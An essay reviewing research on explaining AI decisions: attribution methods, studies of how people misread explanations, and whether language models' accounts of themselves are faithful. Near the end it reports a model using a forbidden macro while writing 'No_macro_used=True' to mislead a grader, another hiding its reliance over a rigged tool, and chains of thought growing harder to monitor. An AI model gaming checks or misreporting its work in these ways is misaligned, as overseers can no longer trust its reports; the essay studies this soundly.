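v(S) = similarity(answer using only S, answer using all tools)

A tool gets a high score if the agent's answer changes a lot without it. When Horovicz asked an agent to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. In a test with four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool scored highest for six of the seven prompts.

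These tests are small and use clear-cut tasks. Horovicz also checked the scores by removing the top tool and measuring how similar the new answer was to the original, but the scores are calculated from that same similarity. The check therefore shows that the calculation works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the right tool ranked first.

The method needs about 130 runs for eight tools, so it suits a developer deciding which tools to keep better than a user waiting for a reply. It also ignores the order in which the agent used its tools and doesn't separately measure how they work together. A programmer who asks why an agent deleted a file would learn that the file-editing tool mattered, which they presumably already knew.

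### Which training data mattered?

*Training-data influence* is an estimate of how an output would change if the model had not learned from a particular example. It comes closest to answering "Where did you get that?" when a chatbot has answered from memory. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classification that lists data influence among the ways to explain a whole model. The classification also lists *data grounding*, in which a system retrieves documents and bases its answer on them, among the ways to explain a single output.

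A text can influence an answer without being a source in the ordinary sense. It may have affected the wording without containing the fact, or it may be one of many texts that each had a tiny influence. Data grounding at least gives the user a particular document to read.

### Why none of this is evidence that an answer is true

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a cockroach went to space before a moon jellyfish. Token attribution might give high scores to "cockroach" and "space", but it might do the same for a correct answer. A training-data method might find a web page containing the same mistake. Both explanations could accurately describe how the chatbot produced the wrong answer.

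Tool attribution has the same limitation. AgentSHAP's formula compares each answer with the agent's full answer, not with the facts. If a stock-price tool returns last week's price and the agent repeats it, the tool will get a high score for contributing to a wrong answer.

Prompt counterfactuals could identify which words in a prompt lead a chatbot to make things up, but only if the classifier they rely on can detect fabrications. The classifier can rate any characteristic, and Goethals and colleagues mention fabricated content as one possibility. The evidence about what is true would then come from the classifier and whatever it had checked.

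Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that a language model's false statements can look correct until someone examines them carefully. An explanation method can help by showing which document or tool to check first.

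## What do people wrongly conclude when an explanation does not fit their question?

People who get an explanation that doesn't answer their question often work out an answer from it instead of noticing the mismatch and asking for another explanation. In a study published in September 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to see how this happens. They then built the Explanation Navigator, a conversational explainer designed to correct the resulting mistakes, and tested it on 316 people.

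The nine interviewees had all applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each considered the case of "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit and scored 31 but needed 50 for approval. They saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of feature-response curves for this score, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using only that explanation and described their reasoning.

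None of the three explanations can answer all four questions. The table shows how many interviewees drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would increasing this feature raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Answerable |
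| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | Answerable | Answerable |

All nine judged a feature's importance by the size or shape of its curve. One said that the on-time payment rate had the steepest curve, "so it affected the current result the most". Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, although the smallest change may leave out the feature that counted most, as it did with Ana's payment record. One person saw in the attribution that three features had contributed negatively, and concluded that their values must be low and should go up. That would be the wrong advice for Ben, who had too many loans.

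These conclusions are unsupported but not always false. An important feature often does have a steep curve, and a poor payment record does need to improve. The shortcuts probably feel reliable because they often work and the chart doesn't show when they fail.

Xuan and colleagues write that interviewees rarely concluded that the information they wanted was missing. Their table suggests this problem was less common, listing someone who made the mistake in 34 of the 63 cases where the explanation lacked the answer, just over half. But that count leaves out a risky step that everyone took with the curves, adding up the effects of several changes.

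The interview itself may have encouraged mistakes. A researcher who asks "Which three features had the biggest impact?" seems to imply that the chart shows this, and people may guess rather than admit that they can't tell. The later experiment addressed this by including "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, after the programmers' term "leaky abstraction". An abstraction hides details so that people can use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when they need those details after all. For example, a folder on a company server looks like any other folder on a laptop until the connection fails.

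An explanation leaks when users have to know how a program produced it to tell whether it answers their question. The same chart can leak for one question and not for another. Someone who wants to know what a better payment record would do for Alex can read the curve without thinking about how the program drew it. Someone who wants to know which feature mattered most needs to realize that the program never measured that. Users who don't know how the program made the chart invent their own account of how it works and reason from that.

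The idea is useful because it implies that neither the user nor the chart is solely at fault, and that making a chart easier to read won't prevent the problem. It is less certain that people actually reason this way, because the evidence is what nine people said when a researcher asked them to justify their answers, and people can invent a justification afterwards.

### Why a second explanation did not help

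The interviewees next saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. They tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive, and either used the others to confirm it or ignored them. One person had ranked the features by their curves, noticed that the attribution matched this ranking, and took the match as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and used the curves for everything.

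Finally, they tried an ordinary conversational explainer, which picked a suitable method for each question but didn't comment on the explanation the person had started with. After reading about attributions, one interviewee still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another found it "very confusing" that the most important features across all applicants differed from those for Alex.

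Xuan and colleagues support these findings with quotations but don't report how many people's conclusions the dashboard or the explainer corrected. The failures make sense, though, because someone who gets a correct answer from a new chart doesn't learn why the old chart couldn't provide it.

### The same mistakes in larger groups

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested for such mistakes with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predict disease risk and, for each one, judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the statements. For example, a chart of each feature's importance to the whole model showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index raised the predicted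 risk.

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognized what it didn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of the prediction as two features vary | 85% | About 24% |
| Global feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression results. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people recognized what was missing less often than that for every explanation except the counterfactual. The plot, which resembles a response curve for two features at once, was the easiest to read, but about three quarters of readers thought it either showed which features mattered most or ruled this out.

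The researchers conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for this is limited. Only the counterfactual clearly differed from the others in the right-hand column, and participants judged just one such statement per explanation, so some statements may have been harder than others. General knowledge may also have misled people, since most would expect a higher body mass index to raise the risk of diabetes, whatever the chart showed.

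People who wrongly thought an explanation settled whether a statement was true were more confident on average than those who recognized that it didn't, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four explanations. People who were good at understanding the information in the explanations were no better than others at noticing what was missing.

Another common mistake is to treat an explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model. All nine interviewees did this when they assumed that the slopes of Alex's curves would apply to other applicants. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how well people can understand a model from explanations of single predictions. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. They explored a table of 16 loan requests in which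 colours showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Then they wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. During the study, they also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before any explanation | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
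| Rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 (chance: 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating of their own understanding. Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand something until they have to explain it or use what they know. The online group ended up rating their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanation.

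The study shows that people can feel they understand a model and still predict it only slightly better than chance. Some participants assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction, and they called the AI illogical when they found an exception. People understandably think less of their understanding after a bad test result. The study also had no group that took the test without explanations, so it doesn't show how much participants learned from the explanations.

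### Correcting a misreading in four steps

Research on learning suggests that people often keep a misconception if a teacher only tells them the correct fact. It works better to point out the mistake, say why it is wrong and then give the right answer. The Explanation Navigator applies this approach to explanations. Suppose Ana is looking at her response curves and asks, "What hurt my score most?"

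1. The Navigator works out what she wants to know, which is how the features rank.
2. It checks whether the curves can show this. It has a written description of each method, covering what the method is for, how it works and what nobody can infer from it.
3. It tells her that the curves can't answer her question, because they test one feature at a time and don't measure how much each feature contributed to her current score.
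4. It shows her an attribution and says why this suits her question. The curves stay on the screen so that she can compare the two.

If Ana had asked what a third loan would do to her score, the Navigator would have answered from the curve straight away. It mentions a limit only when it affects the user's question. Listing every limit in advance would leave her to work out which ones mattered.

A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary programs compute the explanations. The developers have to write the descriptions, and they included the misreadings they had heard in the interviews. The Navigator is therefore best suited to handling mistakes that researchers already know about.

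### Did it work?

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator with attributions and response curves but not with counterfactuals. They randomly assigned participants to six groups of 51 to 54 people, three for each type of explanation. One group saw only the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second could question a chatbot that carried out the Navigator's first three steps, so it disclosed the relevant limit but offered no alternative. The third had the full Navigator.

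The chatbot groups practised on two sample applicants. Everyone then answered, without a chatbot, ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of these questions, and for the other six the correct choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Attribution, answerable questions | Attribution, unanswerable questions | Response curve, unanswerable questions |
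|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits disclosed | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits disclosed and a fitting explanation added | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People scored low without a chatbot. Judging by the sample questions in the paper, random guessing would produce "cannot tell" for about 28% of the unanswerable questions about attributions. People who saw only an attribution did no better than that, and those who saw only a curve did worse, even though the introduction had told everyone that the quiz was about whether the chart gave them enough information. So the interviewees' mistakes can't all have come from the pressure to give an answer.

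Disclosing the limits helped with both types of explanation. Adding a fitting explanation helped further, by 26.3 percentage points for curves and 16.0 for attributions. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a second explanation makes the limits of the first clearer. That seems plausible, since it is easier to accept that a curve doesn't rank features after seeing a chart that does.

The paper also reports overall scores, but two of the three for attributions don't match the separate scores. For example, 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on six should give 44.3% overall, but the paper reports 49.3%. The separate scores are more informative because reading a chart and recognizing its limits are different skills.

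### Did people just learn to say "cannot tell"?

"Cannot tell" was the correct answer to six of the ten questions, so a person who chose it every time would have scored 60%, more than the groups without a chatbot scored. The chatbots repeatedly told people what a chart couldn't show, which may have led some people to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure.

If people had chosen it indiscriminately, they would have done worse on the answerable questions. With attributions, they did better, by about 12 points with disclosure alone and 13 with the full Navigator. With curves, the Navigator group improved by 13.4 points, but the effect of disclosure alone is less clear. The overall scores imply that accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly with disclosure alone, from about 76% to 72%, and some people may have become too cautious. But the researchers found no significant difference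 between the two chatbot groups on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with an implied gap of 17 points.

People may also have learned the answers to particular types of question. The chatbot instructions suggested questions, including "Would improving this applicant's on-time payment rate increase their score?", which is almost the same as one in the quiz, and told people to find out what the chart could and couldn't show. What people learned was true, and they had to apply it to new applicants, but the groups without a chatbot had no such practice and spent about ten minutes on the study instead of sixteen. A fairer comparison would have given those groups a printed list of the chart's limits to study.

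The experiment also had no group that received a fitting explanation without hearing about the limits, which is what an ordinary conversational explainer provides. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because such explanations hadn't reliably corrected people in the interviews. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the Navigator's success depends on the disclosure and how much the fitting explanation would have achieved by itself.

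The quiz also didn't test whether people got what they wanted. Someone who asks which feature mattered most wants to know the feature, and "cannot tell from this explanation" correctly answers only a question about the chart. The Navigator shows users another explanation that contains the answer, but the researchers didn't measure whether users understood or remembered it.

When the researchers checked 100 questions that users had typed, they found that the Navigator had picked a suitable explanation tool for 83. They don't report how often it was right about a chart's limits. If it wrongly told users that a chart couldn't answer their question, it would create a new misunderstanding.

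### How often do questions go beyond the chart?

Xuan and colleagues report that 77.5% of the questions people typed were out of scope, meaning the chart on the screen couldn't answer them. The figure comes from an artificial situation, so it is weak evidence that explanations miss most of what people want to know. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and they averaged 11 or 12 in total, so most of them probably stopped soon after reaching the minimum. The researchers also told them to explore the chart's limits and gave them suggested questions to click on. The researchers used a language model to classify which questions were out of scope, and they treat the result as exploratory.

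An out-of-scope question doesn't necessarily mean that someone misread the explanation either. They may just want to know what a term on a chart means, such as "credit used". With the full Navigator, about a third of these questions didn't lead to another explanation, mostly because people were asking what a term meant or how the AI system worked in general.

When people's questions went beyond the chart they were shown, those looking at an attribution most often asked what to change, and those looking at a curve most often asked which feature mattered most. The other group's chart could have at least partly answered each question.

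### Taking an explanation as proof

People also use explanations to judge whether a prediction is correct, which none of these methods can show. Experts do so too.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with one of two popular explanation tools. They built six common problems into the task. For one, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

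The chart with the jump accurately showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently, but it couldn't show whether 38-year-olds really earned more. The data scientists had to look at the data to find that out, and some used the chart as a reason not to look.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw false charts, in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did pay some attention to the charts. But they were no less willing to deploy the model, and few said anything looked suspicious. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Kaur (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users had misused such tools or trusted them too much.

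Talking to an explainer might make people more critical, because they can question whatever they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applicants. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. Some saw no explanation, some could view five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and the rest could get the same explanations through one of three chatbots. Two of the chatbots offered fixed questions, and one of these also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own. The third used the language model GPT-4 and let people type whatever they liked.

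| What people had | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| The same, with comparison to own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chatbot using GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

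All four ways of providing explanations increased overreliance, making people much more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. People also seemed more willing to accept its help when they were wrong, though this improvement was significant only for the first fixed-question chatbot. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Kim and colleagues' chatbot explanations similarly made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

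Most of the increase in overreliance appeared with the dashboard, so conversation wasn't the main cause. Overreliance was significantly higher with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard, but not with the chatbots that used fixed questions. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were also the worst at identifying which features the AI had relied on, so its fluent replies may have persuaded them without informing them. He et al. attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, but they didn't test for it directly.

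The figures for wrong predictions are not very reliable because each person saw only about three wrong predictions. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might explain the same evidence better or might only be more persuasive.

### When explanations do improve understanding

Other studies have found clear benefits. These include the tests of TalkToModel and SimXAI and the study in which an expert answered questions about heatmaps. Xuan and colleagues (2023) also describe a study in which interactive explanations helped people understand an algorithm for university admissions, and another in which people understood a model better when they saw several counterfactuals. Seeing more than one might also help people avoid the mistake that seven of the nine interviewees made, since two different sets of changes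 that both lead to approval can't both consist of the most important features.

These results are compatible with the misreadings because the studies measured different things. The tests of TalkToModel and SimXAI included only questions that the system could answer. In the Navigator experiment, people who saw only an attribution also got about two thirds of the answerable questions right. A researcher who asked only those questions would have concluded that these people understood the chart. Xuan and colleagues recommend that every such test include some questions the explanation can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option.

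There are simpler remedies than a conversational system, but the evidence for them varies. He and colleagues cite one experiment in which a tutorial about an AI system's weaknesses reduced overreliance, and another in which making people think harder before accepting the AI's advice helped. Their own similar attempt, the chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the user's, had no significant benefit over the plainer version. Chromik and colleagues found that people valued having their understanding tested. In the moderated group, 85% agreed that the procedure had helped them judge how well they understood the AI, compared with 69% in the online group. Few people who have just lost a phone contract will want to be tested, so this suits staff who use a system every day.

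Stating an explanation's limits takes little effort, but it has a drawback for whoever provides the explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that disclosing limits may not prevent misreadings and could reduce users' trust. The Navigator experiment partly supports this. People who were told the limits of an attribution but given no other explanation rated it as less detailed than people who were not told. Those who also got a fitting explanation did not rate it lower. A lender might therefore hesitate to mention the limits, even though the lower rating was more accurate.

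The most common misreadings are few and predictable, so a lender could also print a warning beside each chart. The warning under a response curve might say, "A steep line does not mean that this factor lowered your score the most." Xuan and colleagues didn't test such warnings. Their group without a chatbot read a note on what the chart showed, but it didn't mention the common misreadings.

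## Does a language model's account of itself answer the question?

When a user asks a chatbot "How did you get this?", the language model usually generates its explanation as new text, one token at a time, like any other reply. MYCIN could print the rules behind a conclusion because the program kept a record of them, but a chatbot normally has no such record.

The conversation often contains enough to write a convincing account of how a model reached its answer. If a chatbot says that 17 × 24 is 408, someone who knows nothing about how it works could add, "I multiplied 17 by 20, then by 4, and added the results." The model may have done that, or it may have learned the product from its training data, and the sentence would read the same either way. The model has one advantage over an outsider, because its internal activity from earlier in the conversation can influence what it writes. But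 people who judge a chatbot's explanations by reading them can tell only whether they make sense, so training on those judgements rewards explanations that make sense.

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, observe that prompt-based explanations tend to favour plausibility over strict faithfulness. A plausible explanation may be enough for someone who wants a justification, such as the operator of a system that flags a bus on a bike path in a drone image. But a developer trying to get rid of the system's false alarms needs to know what actually triggered them.

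Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward, because the answer can depend on it. Still, the answer may have been fixed before the model began writing, or the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the result.

### Changing the input

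A developer can test a model's account of its decision by checking what it predicts. Suppose a lender screens applications with a language model, which refuses a customer and gives "three late payments" as the reason. If that is right, the model should approve the same application without the late payments, and changing only the postcode should still lead to a refusal. The developer can run each version of the application 20 times, since the output varies. The results below are invented.

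| Version of the application | What the account predicts | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Refusal | 19 |
| No late payments | Approval | 17 |
| Three late payments, different postcode | Refusal | 2 |

Both predictions fail, and the account leaves out the postcode, which accounts for most of the difference in refusals. The developer needed both edits to find this out, because a model with two reasons, each enough for a refusal, would also refuse the customer without the late payments. The account would then be incomplete but true. The last row rules this out, because the late payments alone rarely lead to a refusal.

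Passing the test proves less than failing it. Most people would guess that a lender prefers customers without late payments, so they could predict the approval without reading any explanation. Researchers therefore measure how well people predict a model's answers to altered questions with and without the account. They call this *counterfactual simulatability*, and the benefit of an explanation is:

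Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add an influence to the prompt and see whether the model's account mentions it. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and picks B for 25 of them. The researchers then add "My teacher thinks the answer is B" to every question, and the model picks B 65 times. About 40 of those answers are due to the hint. If only 10 of the 65 explanations mention the teacher, then at least about 30 leave out the hint that decided the answer, even if their other reasons sound sensible.

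This test can also give models too much credit. A model can see the teacher's opinion, so it might mention it because doing so is polite, even when the opinion didn't affect the answer. Researchers should check how often models mention the opinion when they would have picked B without it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a similar setup with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when that line was removed, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

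This is only half of a hint test, because the researchers showed that the clue changed the output but didn't ask the model to explain its choice. If they had, its explanation might have mentioned the reward. They also warn that the behaviour is brittle.

### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

The main evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026). Hong and Roth accept that these accounts may be unfaithful and ask whether they are useful anyway.

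The researchers used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For the human part of the study, they took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, once in a chain of thought and once in a justification written afterwards. They altered each question in seven ways. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered one. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

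| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption ("if A were not B but C") | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
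| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, unless very few volunteers changed their predictions between phases. The paper also doesn't describe a comparison group that made a second round of predictions without explanations, so some of the gain may come from practice.

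Explanations made people more confident that they could predict GPT-4 (from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5) but hardly improved their accuracy. Kim and colleagues' participants likewise became more confident in their wrong answers after reading a chatbot's explanation.

According to the volunteers' comments, explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches for eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition they hadn't discussed. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and had no idea what GPT-4 would answer once the conditions were different.

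Some explanations were misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The gains were much larger when other language models made the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They also made these judges less likely to assume that altering the question would leave the answer unchanged, especially when the original answer was wrong. But the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. Their predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50%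 by chance. The judges' results are therefore weak evidence about whether explanations help people.

Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help users understand a model's behaviour. Their evidence is good for language models but weak for people, at least for this kind of question. It also concerns GPT-4, and newer models may write more informative or more persuasive accounts.

### What models leave out

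Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's checks on its models before release. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using a macro, a shorthand that expands into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script, which was in effect a false explanation of its own work that nobody had requested. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, although its written output didn't mention this.

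In the other case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Two methods of examining its internal activity suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that result. A user who saw the model run the code would naturally, but wrongly, think the answer came from the tool.

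Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the steps it does write may not be the ones it needed.

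Models do have some ability to report on their internal states, though. In 2025, Lindsey tested this by inserting a pattern that represents a concept into a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that models could sometimes, but not always, report what the concept was. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than an ordinary explanation, because the text of the conversation contains no clue to the right answer. But naming a concept is easier for a model than fully explaining why it gave an answer.

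### Asking for a reason can change the decision

Even a faithful account can explain a different decision from the one the model would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 language models choose between risky options, such as gambles with different payoffs. They asked the models for the choice alone, for a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or for a choice with a short mathematical explanation. Asking for an explanation affected the choices.

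Suppose a model can take a certain $60 or a 70% chance of $100. The gamble is worth 0.7 × $100 = $70 on average, so a model that maximizes its expected payoff will take it. Suppose also that the model picks the $60 when the user asks only for a choice, but picks the gamble when the user also asks for a reason. The explanation "the gamble has a higher expected value" may accurately explain why the model picked the gamble, but it doesn't explain why the model picked the $60 when asked only for a choice.

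Ge and colleagues measured how stable each model's choices were with this formula:

Consistency = 1 − average of (highest choice rate − lowest choice rate)

The choice rate is how often the model picks a given option, and the formula compares the rates under the three types of request. If a model took the gamble in 2 of 10 runs with no explanation, 7 of 10 with a short one and 5 of 10 with a mathematical one, its consistency for that choice would be 1 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. Ten runs will produce some differences by chance, but the researchers report that their findings changed little when they used 50.

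Models trained for mathematical reasoning were more consistent than ordinary conversational models. Several, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed their choices. Most conversational models moved closer to maximizing their expected payoff when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, and often moved away again when they had to explain it mathematically. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and moved further away with either kind of explanation.

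The researchers didn't test whether the model's choice depends on giving the explanation before or after it. If the explanation comes first, the model may base its choice on what it has just written. If it comes afterwards, the request itself must have affected the choice. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it can't show how often a request for an explanation would reverse a decision about a loan.

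Asking "why?" in the same chat after a model gives a decision doesn't change that decision. The explanation is more likely not to match the original decision when a company runs the case again to produce it. For example, a lender might have a model answer only "approve" or "refuse" for thousands of applications, then run one again to get reasons when a refused customer complains. The new run might approve the customer. The lender could check that both runs gave the same decision, but they could still have reached it for different reasons.

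### Turning attribution scores into prose

A language model can also explain another model's prediction by describing the scores from an attribution method. Researchers can then check the explanation against the scores, much as SimXAI's builders checked its replies against the output of its functions.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested this on 100 predictions, including whether students would pass an exam and whether borrowers were good credit risks. The language model received a table of SHAP scores and wrote a short text about the four most important features. A second step extracted each feature's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction from the text. An ordinary program then compared these with the table.

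One text about a student contained all three types of error. It misstated how often the student went out, put two features in the wrong order, and said that weekend drinking had improved the student's chances of passing when it had reduced them.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the starting set of 100 texts, and 31 of them contained at least one error. The usual error rate was presumably lower, because He and Martens deliberately picked the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. Across the 400 features the texts covered, the accuracy figures imply about 40 wrong ranks, 17 wrong directions and 4 wrong values. Swapping two features counts as two errors, so the count of wrong ranks makes the problem look worse than it is. A wrong direction is more serious, since it could lead a loan applicant to think that late payments had helped.

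Most of these errors were easy to fix. He and Martens had a language model revise each text after it was told which features it had described wrongly and whether the mistake was in the rank, value or direction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of revision reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. (The initial count was 30 instead of 31 because the extraction step also makes mistakes.) More detailed instructions on how to correct the errors left 8 or 9 faulty texts, but each design was run only once, which is too little to show that the extra detail did harm. Adding an agent that suggested how to make the text smoother made the rankings less accurate on four of the five datasets.

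The check misses another kind of unsupported statement. One text reports that a student's five past failures reduced the chance of passing, and adds that many failures indicate "low educational engagement". SHAP provides the score for past failures, but the language model added the reason they matter, and the text would pass the check even if that reason were false. A refused customer who reads that late payments "suggest financial difficulty" might think the credit model had reached this conclusion, when it had only learned a statistical pattern. The check also assumes that the SHAP scores describe the model accurately.

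### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can avoid asking a model for an account by examining its *activations*, the lists of numbers that it computes while it processes text. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the macro and arithmetic cases is called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that the researchers train together:

1. The first receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it.
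2. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original list of numbers.
3. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

The score for a reconstruction is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means the reconstruction was perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations. Most of this information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

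A description can still contain false statements, because the training doesn't check individual sentences. The researchers found false claims about the text the model was reading "at a substantial rate", and further training didn't reduce the rate. For one passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes.

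Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture things that affect the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the second language model to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activation. When the change was strong enough, Opus usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the researchers say this kind of steering worked only about half the time. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus more likely to give an odd number, which the user had asked for.

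These experiments test whether changing an account changes the behaviour, which goes further than checking whether the account sounds reasonable. But they cover only a few cases, and the measured error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can directly check whether a model really "believes" that it is taking a test, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence and found that the tool reported this belief more often in situations that should cause it.

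The tool's output is also poorly suited to an ordinary user who asks "How did you get this?" It produces a separate description for each token, with some errors, and the reader has to pick out the themes. In their case studies, the researchers use it to form hypotheses and then check them with other methods. A public demonstration, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), lets people try the tool on two open models and warns that its explanations can be incorrect.

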